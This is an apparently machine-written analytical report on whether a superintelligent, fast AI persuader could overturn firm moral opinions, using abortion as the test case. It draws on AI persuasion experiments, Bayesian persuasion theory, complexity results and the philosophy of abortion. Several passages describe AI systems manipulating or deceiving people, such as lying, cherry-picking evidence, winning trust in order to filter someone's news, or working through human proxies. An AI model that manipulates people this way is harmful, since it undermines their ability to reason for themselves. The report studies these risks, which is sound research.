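# Whether a very intelligent, very fast persuader could change firmly held moral opinions through conversation alone

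## The thought experiment and what would count as success

Chatbots that can argue have revived an old question about the limits of persuasion. A short chat can change someone's mind about a restaurant or a phone contract, but people who have made up their minds on a question such as abortion mostly seem not to change them. It is unclear whether this is because nobody has argued with them well enough or because conversation alone cannot change such opinions.

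A thought experiment puts the question in a form that evidence can help answer. A woman has believed for twenty years that abortion is wrong, and a man has believed for just as long that it is every woman's right. Each sits at a keyboard and exchanges messages with an agent that is at least as intelligent as the cleverest people and thinks and types far faster. The agent can read what they write and write whatever it likes, but it can do nothing else. Its task is to persuade each of them to adopt the other's view. This report calls the agent the fast persuader and the woman and the man its persuadees.

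The 2023 forum post *Could a superintelligence out argue a doomer* describes a similar thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI tries to convince a confident "doomer" (someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) that catastrophe is unlikely. The AI may not use bribes, blackmail or brain tampering. The post infers that if the AI could rationally convince the doomer, doom probably is unlikely. That inference depends heavily on the word "rationally", as the case of abortion shows. If the same persuader won over both the woman and the man, they would have swapped opinions, and its success could hardly be evidence that both new opinions are true.

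The fast persuader has several advantages at once, and they need not all help.

- Quality of reasoning: it finds better arguments, and sees sooner where the persuadee's own argument is weak.
- Speed of thought: if it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a ten-second pause between messages gives it nearly three hours to plan a reply.
- Speed of typing: this raises its throughput, the amount of text it delivers in a given time, although the persuadee still reads at a human pace.
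- Breadth of knowledge: it can draw on embryology, case law, public health statistics and the theology of the persuadee's own church.
- Knowledge of the listener: it may know her history, her worries and which sources she trusts.

An experiment that isolates one of a persuader's advantages, such as speed, depth of thought or knowledge of the listener, leaves the others untested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length, which suggests that the AI's advantage comes more from speed and volume than from depth of thought. Findings conflict on how much knowledge of the listener helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one team that found messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive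 and another that found only small gains from personalisation.

### What "conversation alone" leaves out

The restriction to conversation rules out bribes, threats, drugs and control of the persuadee's surroundings. Since anyone can type a bribe or a threat, the restriction must depend on how the words influence the person rather than on the medium. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents that influence one another, offers definitions that also apply to people. A persuader provides information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, while a coercer changes what the target stands to lose by threatening and imposing penalties. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) similarly treats persuasion as the part of influence that appeals to a person's thinking and decision-making.

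"A ban will drive some women to dangerous clinics" and "you will one day regret having defended this" are both arguments under this test, even if they are unpleasant to read. "I will tell your employer about your own abortion" is coercion, so it fails. Payment also fails, because a thousand dollars gives the woman a reason to say she has changed her mind but no reason to think abortion acceptable.

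Control of surroundings needs more care, because a persuader can gain it through conversation. The persuadee has to be free to stop, look things up, sleep on it and ask her priest or her doctor. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation, as long as people come to trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off. Ten conversations would still count as conversation alone. But Barnes also describes an AI assistant that people trust so much that they let it filter the news they see, and a persuader in that position has begun to control their surroundings.

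Lying is the hard case. A false statistic passes through the persuadee's own reasoning just as a true one does, and she may end up sincerely believing the conclusion, which a bribe on its own does not achieve. Yet the result hangs on her not checking. Authors classify it differently:

- *Inter-Agent Influence* treats deception as a separate process that takes different skills, namely spotting what the target cannot verify and keeping a false story consistent.
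- McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and defines persuasion as influence without coercion, force or manipulation.
- *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) puts manipulation inside persuasion, as the covert sibling of "rational persuasion", which works by reason, evidence and sound argument.
- *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has the two overlap, with manipulation often hiding the influencer's intentions or playing on emotional weak points.

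Even the strictest of these ideas allows one-sided persuasion. McKenna uses a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which has four conditions: A gets B to adopt an attitude; A does so only by giving B reasons; B adopts the attitude because B recognises some of those reasons; and A intends all of this. A persuader that quotes every sound study on its own side and none on the other meets all four, and leaves the persuadee with a lopsided picture without telling a lie. It therefore makes sense to run the thought experiment in two versions, one with a persuader that asserts only what it believes to be true and one with a persuader that may also lie, because success in the second would be little evidence of what the first could do.

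Much of the disagreement over "superpersuasion", meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans, comes from where people draw these lines. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, used the word in its headline for the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI systems out-persuade human experts. But if the best human persuaders change their listeners' views only a little, an AI can beat them and still change views only a little. McKenna makes the same point against the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who warns of "hyper-persuasive" AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a larger effect, comparing superhuman persuasion to an adult talking a child into acting against the child's interest. One of its examples, however, is an AI that wins a dictator's help in exchange for technological or political advantages, which the persuader in this thought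 experiment cannot offer.

In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that some sceptics count persuasion as a success only if the AI manages it cold, on the first attempt, on everyone and with only text. He replies that if persuasion needs a human presence, the AI can get one, at worst by giving a person an earpiece and telling them what to do. This seems right as a forecast about AI at large in the world, since such a system would use whatever means it had. The thought experiment deliberately excludes human help to find out how much conversation can achieve alone. One can therefore accept Mowshowitz's forecast and still doubt that conversation alone would be enough.

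### What makes a moral opinion firm

The thought experiment concerns people who hold their moral opinions firmly. It excludes, for example, the many people who would revise their opinion on abortion after a casual conversation. "Firm" covers four properties, and an opinion can have some of them without the others.

Importance is how much the person cares about the question. Certainty is how sure they are of their answer. A moral philosopher may think abortion is one of the gravest moral questions and remain quite unsure about it, while someone who never thinks about it may have no doubts. Moral conviction is the sense that an opinion rests on right and wrong rather than on preference or convention. Someone might favour legal abortion because bans are expensive to enforce, or oppose it because their local party does, and have no moral conviction either way. The last property is the opinion's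 tie to identity, meaning how much it matters to the person's sense of who they are and to their standing among people they care about. The woman at the keyboard may have met her closest friends through a pregnancy charity, and the man may have spent his weekends escorting patients into a clinic. If either of them changed sides, they would lose some of that identity or standing as well as the argument.

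An opinion is fully firm when it scores high on all four, and researchers can ask about each one separately in surveys. The definition leaves open whether each one makes an opinion harder to change, which experiments would have to test.

The tie to identity also complicates what it means to change someone's mind. Barnes separates beliefs people truly hold, which strongly inform what they do, from beliefs they profess mainly to show membership in a group. She guesses that the second kind is easier to change and matters less. The same statement about abortion can express either kind. A person might change her mind privately but keep stating her old view at church, or tell a persistent chatbot that she now agrees with it and still vote as she always has.

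The opinion also needs a fixed wording. "Abortion is morally wrong", "abortion should be illegal" and "abortion should be illegal after twelve weeks" are three different claims, and a person can give up any one and keep the others. A persuader that moves the woman from the second claim to the third has changed her view of the law but may not have changed her moral view.

### From ratings to conversions

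Researchers usually measure opinion with a rating scale. The person being persuaded reads a statement, such as "abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy", and marks a number from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

Rating people's opinions only after the conversation reveals little, and even ratings before and after can mislead, because the news may have changed in the meantime or the survey itself may have set people thinking. So researchers also survey a control group that has no conversation, or has one about something unrelated. They assign people to groups at random, because those who volunteer to argue about abortion may be unusually open to argument, or unusually closed to it. The method can be simple. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) assigned readers to one of five essays about AI by the last digit of their birth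 dates, which is unrelated to how persuadable they are, and later followed up to see whether they had stayed convinced.

The persuasive effect is then a subtraction:

persuasive effect = average rating after the conversation − average rating in the control group

If those who talked average 41 on the scale and the control group averages 33, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Studies that compare shares of people use the same unit. If 30% of one group and 40% of the other support a law, the difference is 10 pp, but these points measure a difference in how many people support the law, not distance along a scale. Barnes uses the unit in this second sense when she says that the propaganda effects she has seen are small, around 1 to 2 pp of vote share.

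The average change in opinion doesn't show how much each person changed. Suppose 100 people all begin at 0, completely opposed to legal abortion in the first three months, and the control group stays there. If the average after the conversation is 10, everyone could have moved to 10, or a few people could have moved much further while the rest stayed at 0.

| | Everyone moves 10 points | One person in ten moves 100 points |
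|---|---|---|
| Ratings afterwards | 100 people at 10 | 90 people at 0, 10 people at 100 |
| Average rating | 10 | 10 |
| Persuasive effect | 10 pp | 10 pp |
| People now above the midpoint | 0 | 10 |

In the left-hand column, the persuader has slightly softened the views of all 100 people, but they all still oppose legal abortion. In the right-hand column, it has reversed the opinions of ten people and had no effect on the other ninety. Only the second result shows that talk can overturn a firm moral opinion, and both results count against the claim that it can do so reliably.

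An average rise of 10 points can also occur when people move in opposite directions. Among 100 people who start nearer the middle, 60 could move 25 points towards the persuader's side, 25 could move 20 points away from it, and the rest could stay put, and the average would rise by 10. A study can only distinguish these cases if it reports the full spread of ratings, or at least the share of people above the midpoint in the groups with and without the conversation. Even then, it can only measure net conversion, which is the number of people who crossed the midpoint towards the persuader's side minus the number who crossed the other way, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the conversation.

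### Four standards of success

The weakest standard is a measurable average shift, which large studies can meet with very small effects. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 30 points, 10,000 people in each group are enough to distinguish a 1-point shift from chance. Such a result shows that talk has some influence on the opinion, but everyone could still have stayed on the side where they began.

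Converting some people is a stricter criterion, which requires that some persuadees cross the midpoint who otherwise would not have. A shift of 4 points converts someone at 48 but leaves someone at 5 on the same side, so a conversion rate is little evidence about firm opinions unless the study reports how many of the converts held one. Some people also switch sides unprompted. Barnes cites a figure of about 5% of Americans who changed their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Party leaning is different from a view on abortion, but the figure gives a sense of how seldom people ordinarily switch.

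For a conversion to count as lasting, it must still hold at a later date. Burtell and Woodside cite a 1953 warning by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues that a person may seem persuaded yet show no persistent change in behaviour. They also borrow Hovland's distinction between an opinion, the answer someone usually gives to a particular question, and an attitude, the inclination to approach or avoid something. If the woman's opinion and attitude have both really changed, six months later she will give the new answer to a stranger who has no stake in it, and her votes and donations will probably have changed too.

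The strongest standard is lasting conversion of nearly everyone, which is what "reliably" literally means. A persuader could fall far short of this standard and still matter. One that permanently converted one opponent in ten could decide a close referendum on abortion law, though it would most likely fail to change a given opponent's mind.

A test at this level has to state its terms in advance. Barnes's test of "highly competent persuasion" is a model for this, though it measures a different outcome. People are told beforehand that they will talk to an AI that may lie to them and can fake videos, and they talk for as long as they want. The AI succeeds if, with a probability of about one half, they then trust it above other sources and continue to do so for the next few days. A test on abortion would have to exclude the fake videos and measure whether people changed sides. The change would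 have to last for months, and the probability of success would have to be something like nine in ten. The persuader would have to change opinions in both directions, among people whose opinions were firm on all four counts, and anyone who ended the conversation after two minutes would count as a failure.

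## What more intelligence and more speed could add, in argument and in formal models

A test that strict is hard to run, but one can still estimate how the fast persuader would do by reasoning from what human persuaders manage, or by using simplified mathematical models to work out how far any persuader could move a listener who reasons well. The answers vary a great deal with the kind of listener, often more than with the persuader's intelligence.

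### Combining the best persuaders

Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are unusually persuasive, but none of them persuades everybody. A preacher may win over a grieving widower but not an engineer, who might be persuaded instead by a friend who goes through the figures with him. If nearly everyone can be persuaded by someone, an agent that had all these persuaders' skills and knew which to use would persuade far more people than any one of them does.

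Some believers in superpersuasion describe this by saying that the agent would command the "convex hull" of human persuasive ability. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all, like a rubber band stretched around a group of nails. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because every point inside the hull is a blend of the original points, and a blend of the preacher and the friend might persuade neither the widower nor the engineer. The agent has to be able to act entirely like whichever of the two suits its listener.

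How much an AI persuader would gain by combining the abilities of many human persuaders depends on whether those humans succeed with the same people. Suppose 22 persuaders can each convert one firm opponent in ten. If their successes are independent, all 22 fail with a given opponent only about 10% of the time (0.9^22), so an agent with their combined abilities would convert about nine in ten. If they all succeed with the same easily led tenth, the agent would still convert only one in ten.

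Attempts to fit the persuader to the listener provide some evidence on whether different people need very different persuaders. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue with British adults about political issues. They gave some of the models the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. The information raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average and by less than 1 point in every version. If people needed very different persuaders, one would expect it to have helped more. Still, a person's age and party are a poor guide to what would move them, and a persuader that had talked to them for hours would know much more.

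Speed would let the agent test many replies before sending one. While the woman waits for an answer, a human persuader at a keyboard usually has time for one draft. The agent could write hundreds, use a mental model of her to predict the next several messages after each, and send the reply with the best predicted result, much as a chess program searches through moves.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried a small version of this in the same experiments. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had argued about political issues, so that it could predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points for open-source models with only basic conversational training,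 but by 0.63 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The team suggests that the commercial models' drafts may have been more alike, which left less to choose between.

An agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could write far more than 12 drafts, but the gain grows slowly with the number of drafts. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 12 lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a thousand about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. A million drafts would therefore roughly triple the gain from 12, raising 2.32 pp to about 7 pp and 0.63 pp to about 1.9 pp. This assumes that predictions stay accurate at the extremes. In practice, a search for the highest score also finds replies whose predicted effect is too high, and a longer search finds more of them. A better understanding of the listener would help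 reduce these errors.

Planning several messages ahead runs into the same difficulty. If the persuader can guess the gist of the woman's next message four times out of five, it will guess six in a row correctly only about 26% of the time. It can replan after each message, so wrong guesses do little harm, but most of its long-range planning would be for conversations that never happen.

### Dogs, bones and missing examples

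Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that intelligence helps much with "social manipulation". They write that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how quickly the returns to an intelligence advantage diminish. They make a similar point about leadership, using scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. These figures are weak evidence about persuasion, since a political career also takes ambition, a party and luck.

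People are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, but they do it by distracting the dog or offering it meat. Meat is a payment, which the thought experiment rules out, so citing this partly concedes the point. A better reply is that people, unlike dogs, can follow reasons. If the woman's opposition to abortion depends on a belief about fetal pain, a persuader can learn that by asking and then address the belief. Some people are far better at this than others. It requires keeping someone's whole position in mind while looking for the part the rest depends on, and intelligence surely helps with that.

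The analogy works better if she wants to keep her opinion, as a dog wants to keep its bone. She might lose her closest friends if she changed sides, and no argument about fetal pain would restore those friendships.

Barak and Edelman's wider argument gives some support to the other side. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short tasks whose results people can judge on their own merits, and its smallest in long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to plan far ahead. A fifteen-minute conversation with a rating before and after looks very much like a short task.

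Other sceptics note that history offers no clear example of a person who could persuade at will. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and nobody seems to have done it repeatedly in very different settings. Hypnotists succeed mainly with people who want to be hypnotised. Beyond a fairly modest level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

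Someone can therefore have a large following with very little power over any particular listener. A preacher who speaks to five million people and convinces one in 500 ends up with 10,000 followers. The fast persuader doesn't get to choose its audience in this way, because in the thought experiment it talks to two people who have already made up their minds.

Believers in superpersuasion answer by citing Muhammad and Hitler. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and by the time he died he led most of Arabia. Hitler joined an obscure party in 1919 and ruled Germany from 1933. These careers suggest extraordinary gifts, but both men also had organisations and armed force behind them, and their followers recruited more followers. It is therefore hard to tell whether either man could have persuaded a determined opponent in a private conversation.

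They answer more generally that the best human performance is seldom the best possible. The strongest human chess players were far below the limit of chess, as computers later showed. But a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and extra intelligence can't improve on that. Sceptics think the limit of persuasion is also low, because persuasion lacks the fixed rules and prompt, clear results that let chess players and chess programs improve, and because the listener pushes back.

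Evidence from political issues suggests that the ceiling on persuasion is at least somewhat above the human level. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat every class of human persuader by more than 4 pp. The small spread among humans of the same class (a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp) therefore doesn't show that they were close to the limit. It is less clear how much further the effect could rise with intelligence. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 17 language models of very different sizes, and each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp. Among the commercial models, however, size made no reliable difference. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 pp, compared with 10.51 pp for GPT-4.5, which was probably a much larger model.

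Size is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and all of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. But if the same slope continued, an effect of 50 percentage points would require about 25 more tenfold increases in model size. Nobody could build such a model, so effects that large, if they are possible at all, will have to come from something other than scale.

Finally, the sceptics argue that a listener has to be willing. The woman can stop reading, refuse to grant a premise or decide beforehand that no argument will count. Willingness can grow during a conversation, and a stranger who listens patiently for half an hour may persuade someone to hear him out who would have refused at the start. But the persuader would have to gain that willingness quickly, since the attempt counts as a failure if the listener leaves after two minutes.

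### How much evidence a firm belief would need

Probability theory puts numbers on the problem, provided that the opinion depends on a belief that evidence can change. Suppose the woman opposes early abortion because she thinks a fetus can feel pain at ten weeks, and gives only a 5% chance to the claim that it cannot. The persuader wants to bring her to 50%, the point at which she is ready to change sides. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes the belief as odds:

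new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A belief of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and a belief of 50% to odds of 1 to 1. So to move someone from 5% to 50%, the persuader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19.

A single finding that strong would be rare, but a knowledgeable persuader can combine weaker ones. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so ten considerations with a ratio of about 1.34 each are enough, since 1.34^10 is about 19. Each need only be about a third more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. On this model, firm beliefs look quite vulnerable to an agent that knows the whole literature.

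The size of the shift depends heavily on whether the considerations are independent. Ten studies that all use the same measurements of fetal brain activity are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If the persuader's ten considerations amount to two independent ones, their combined ratio is about 1.8, and the woman moves from 5% to about 9%. A persuader with broad knowledge could look for unrelated considerations, which would help more than producing many variations of the same one.

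Bayes' rule also implies that evidence cannot persuade some people. If the woman gives the claim no chance, her odds are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. Findings about pain won't change her mind either if her view rests on a moral premise that evidence cannot settle, such as that every human life is sacred from conception.

The persuader's skill can weaken its arguments, because a listener who knows that it could argue either side equally well learns almost nothing from its eloquence. Suppose an ordinary acquaintance gives the woman an impressive argument that a fetus feels no pain at ten weeks. She thinks he would find an argument that good 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, which is enough to raise her belief in the claim from 5% to about 17%. She knows that the fast persuader would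 find an equally impressive argument 99% of the time if the claim were true and 95% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 1.04, which raises her belief only from 5% to 5.2%.

The persuader can get around some of this by giving her things she can check herself. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a published measurement is the same whoever quotes it. But even a list of true facts can mislead her if she doesn't know how the persuader chose them.

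For example, a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 70% of the time, and the woman thinks there is a 5% chance that it is loaded. The persuader truthfully describes ten tosses, all heads. Ten heads are about 29 times as likely with the loaded coin, so if these were the only tosses, she should raise her estimate to about 60%. Then she learns that there were 100 tosses and that the persuader picked out ten of the heads. Either coin would almost certainly land heads at least ten times in 100, so the report is no evidence that the coin is loaded, and she should return to 5%.

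### A listener who knows how the evidence was chosen

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to work out how often a persuader could convince someone who always makes this correction. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts only if that rises to 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the judge sees his choices and he must report the results honestly. As in the thought experiment, he may not bribe or threaten her.

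If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. He designs it to point to guilt every time the defendant is guilty, and three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases, and the defendant is guilty in half of those, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts 60% of defendants, although she believes that only 30% are guilty.

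There is a limit to what the prosecutor can achieve, because a person who reasons well cannot expect a conversation to raise her belief on average. If she did expect it, she would already have a reason to raise her belief now. Over all the ways in which the conversation might go, then, her average belief afterwards must equal her belief beforehand. Call her initial belief *p*, the belief at which she changes sides *t*, and the share of occasions on which she reaches it *q*. On those occasions her belief is at least *t*, and on the others it is at least zero, so her average belief afterwards is at least *q* × *t*. Since the average equals *p*:

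*q* × *t* ≤ *p*, and therefore *q* ≤ *p* ÷ *t*

For the woman, *p* is 5% and *t* is 50%, so the persuader can bring her to the point of changing sides at most 10% of the time. To reach the limit, it would arrange an inquiry that always reports "no pain" if that is true and also reports it one time in 19 if it is false. The other 90% of the time the inquiry reports pain, and she ends up certain that she was right all along. Applied to other initial beliefs, the two calculations give:

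| Initial belief in the claim | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio for each of ten independent considerations | Highest possible chance of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.58 | 2% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.34 | 10% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.15 | 40% |
| 45% | 1.22 | 1.02 | 90% |

To succeed nine times out of ten, the persuader needs a listener who starts at 45%, which is not a firm opinion. More conversations do not raise the limit. A persuader that came back every day and stopped as soon as the listener reached 50% would in effect be running one long inquiry, and the same limit would apply. The limit doesn't depend on the persuader's intelligence either. A more intelligent persuader may get closer to it but cannot exceed it.

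The 10% is the chance of success as the woman herself would judge it beforehand, when she thinks the claim is probably false. If the claim is true and decisive evidence exists, the persuader can show it to her and convince her every time. If the claim is false, honest evidence will bring her to 50% no more than one time in 19.

This limits how often a persuader could make the woman and the man swap opinions. Suppose he supports early abortion because he is 95% sure that a fetus feels no pain at ten weeks, while she is equally sure that it does. Whichever of them is right, the persuader can win that person over to the false view at most about 5% of the time, provided that both know how it selects its evidence. A persuader that reliably converted both would have to exploit a flaw in how at least one of them reasons.

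Real people have such flaws. The theory is about people who "understand how information is generated" (Kamenica 2019) and respond to it rationally. Someone who hears about ten heads and never asks about the other 90 tosses is convinced every time, so the 10% limit does not apply to her.

Requiring the prosecutor to report his results honestly matters less than it seems to. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who is free to hide or distort results can do better than their prosecutor only if the listener doesn't realize he has that freedom.

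Their judge also immediately sees everything that follows from what she knows, which no real person does. The woman may hold two conflicting beliefs without having noticed. Pointing out the conflict gives her no new facts, but it can still change her mind, and a very intelligent persuader should be good at finding such conflicts.

Other flaws make people harder to persuade, and people often give unwelcome evidence less weight than they should. If the woman treats each consideration with a ratio of 1.34 as though the ratio were 1.1, ten of them take her from 5% to only 12%. So the limit doesn't predict how real people will respond, since they may be much easier or much harder to persuade than the judge. But it does imply that a persuader can reliably overturn firm opinions on both sides of a question only if its listeners make mistakes.

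### The cost of finding the right facts

The prosecutor can work out his best plan in a few lines of arithmetic, but real arguments draw on many facts, and one fact can change what another implies. For example, a fall in a country's abortion rate after it legalised abortion may seem to support legalisation, but less so if the country also made contraception free that year.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats the choice of facts as a computational problem. The persuader must determine whether some selection from a list of true facts would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a given threshold. He argues that this problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that one can check a proposed answer quickly, but most computer scientists believe no method finds an answer quickly in every case. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of facts.

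His proof contains an error, according to *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025). It uses cases in which the persuader has to make the listener completely certain, and those cases are easy to solve. True facts can only rule out possibilities, so if some selection of facts rules out every possibility in which the claim is false, the full list does too. The persuader therefore only needs to check whether telling the listener everything would work.

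Grastien then gives a new proof that the problem is hard in general when the persuader is aiming for less than certainty. In the cases he constructs, each fact rules out some possibilities in which the claim is false, which helps the persuader, and some in which it is true, which hurts. The persuader must rule out all the removable unfavourable possibilities and as few favourable ones as it can, so it needs facts that do not overlap. Finding them amounts to solving exact cover, a well-known hard problem. A manager faces the same problem when each worker offers a fixed bundle of shifts and every shift must have exactly one person. The thresholds in Grastien's cases are only a little above 50%, close to the point at which the woman would change sides.

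Wojtowicz's main conclusion stands with the corrected proof. It helps explain why lawyers and campaigners put so much skilled labour into persuasion, and why people can be persuaded even when every relevant fact is public. Someone may know all the facts and never have put together the few that would change her mind, just as she may be able to follow a mathematical proof she could not have discovered.

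Faster thinking shortens the search through possible selections of facts, but the number of selections grows quickly. Twenty facts allow about a million, and each further fact doubles the number. In the worst case, where a persuader has to try every selection, thinking a thousand times faster than a person would let it handle only ten more facts in the same time. Good judgement about where to look would help it more than raw speed.

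Many searches are also much easier than the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is simple if the facts are separate measurements and the claim is about their average, because the persuader can report only the measurements that suit it. The persuader with the coin was in this position, and picking out ten heads took no special intelligence. So extra intelligence helps only when the useful combinations of facts are hard to find. Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate have been trying out arguments for decades, so they have probably found the easy combinations already. The remaining ones may be those that suit one person's particular beliefs, which campaigners have had little reason to look for.

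Wojtowicz's listener is more trusting than the judge, because she accepts each fact without asking what the persuader has left out. The persuader's calculations can also be hard when the listener is wary, though for a different reason. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015), Dughmi and Xu study a listener who, like the judge, is wary, and who chooses among several options whose merits are independent. Even working out how well the persuader could do is then "#P-hard", which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle such as exact cover. More computing power can therefore help against a wary listener too, but only up to the limit that her own reasoning sets.

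### The listener's time

All of these models leave out the time the listener needs to take in what the persuader writes. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of reading speed and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. They cannot go much faster because the eyes take in text during brief pauses, four or five a second, and pick up only seven or eight letters clearly at each. The evidence does not support claims that people can read more than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning.

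In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. Six such replies total 1,764 words, which take 7.4 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. By this rough estimate, reading already fills more than half of the conversation. Even if the AI wrote instantly, the persuadee could read only about 3,330 words in 14 minutes at that speed, 1.9 times as many, and only if she never stopped to think or answer.

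The result depends on how fast the person reads. Someone who reads 175 words a minute can take in about 1.4 times as many words, and someone who reads 300 can take in about 2.4 times as many. Careful reading is slower. Brysbaert cites an estimate of about 200 words a minute for people reading to pass a multiple-choice test, which would allow about 1.6 times as many words. A persuader that wants its arguments to be remembered six months later probably needs people to read at this slower pace.

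Talking instead of typing would not help a fast persuader much. According to studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, only about 15% faster than the average reading speed.

AI systems have therefore already used up much of the advantage that typing speed can give. Elite debaters in the 2026 experiments wrote about 54 words per reply, and the AI's faster pace made replies more than five times as long. A further increase in speed could not double that length for the average reader. Beyond that point, a faster persuader would have to use its speed to choose better words. It could also ask for more of the listener's time. If the woman were willing to come back nine times, ten one-hour conversations would leave room for about 140,000 words, the length of a long book.

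## What arguments about abortion turn on, and why informed people still disagree

In ten hours of conversation, a persuader would soon get past the slogans the woman and the man have both heard many times. It could then turn to the philosophical literature, where the two sides have been answering each other for more than fifty years. It could draw on two of the best-known papers to argue with the woman who thinks abortion is wrong, and on another to argue with the man who thinks it is every woman's right.

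### The violinist

Many opponents of abortion argue that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens to her body. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, doubts that a newly fertilised egg is a person, but grants it for the sake of argument and denies that the conclusion follows.

She asks the reader to imagine waking up in bed connected to an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to help, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours. He will recover if you stay for nine months and die if you unplug yourself. Her argument then goes roughly like this:

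1. You may unplug yourself, although the violinist is a person and will die.
2. So a right to life does not include a right to use another person's body, unless that person has granted it.
3. In at least some pregnancies, the woman has not granted the fetus the use of her body.
4. So in those pregnancies, abortion does not violate the fetus's right to life.

On this view, a right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly, so opponents of abortion still have to show that abortion is unjust.

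The most serious reply, which Boonin (1997) calls the responsibility objection, is that most pregnant women, unlike the kidnapped person in Thomson's story, had sex voluntarily. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, defends abortion rights more broadly than Thomson does, yet she accepts much of this reply. She changes the story so that music lovers join a society whose members draw lots to decide who will be plugged into the next sick violinist. If you joined knowing this and lost the draw, you would have at least some obligation to stay connected. A woman who has sex knowing that she might become pregnant is arguably in a similar position.

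Thomson imagines that people-seeds drift through the air like pollen and take root in carpets. You fit the best screens you can buy, but one is defective and a seed gets in. She thinks the person who grows from it has no right to your house, even though you knew that screens sometimes fail.

Anyone who finds pregnancy more like the lottery than like the seeds can stop at step 3, at least for pregnancies that follow consensual sex. Pregnancy from rape is a harder case for an opponent of abortion, and Warren thinks Thomson's argument is probably conclusive there. But an opponent can still hold that the tie between a woman and her fetus itself creates a duty, a view that the University of Oxford's *Reproductive Health* overview also mentions. Thomson replies that parents have such a duty only if they have taken it on, for example by bringing the baby home.

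Even if the persuader convinced the woman of everything in Thomson's paper, she would not hold the man's view. Thomson thinks it would be indecent to have an abortion in the seventh month to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also denies that a woman has a right to the death of a fetus that could survive outside her body.

### Who counts as a person

Warren wants a stronger conclusion, so she takes up the question Thomson set aside. She points out that "human" can mean a member of our species or a member of the moral community, the set of beings with full moral rights. It is obviously wrong to kill innocent humans in the moral sense, and a fetus is obviously human in the biological sense, but an argument that switches between the two senses does not prove that abortion is wrong.

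To work out who belongs to the moral community, she imagines a space traveller who meets unfamiliar creatures and must decide whether he may eat them. She suggests five traits that matter: consciousness (especially the capacity to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. Her argument is then:

1. Only persons have full moral rights.
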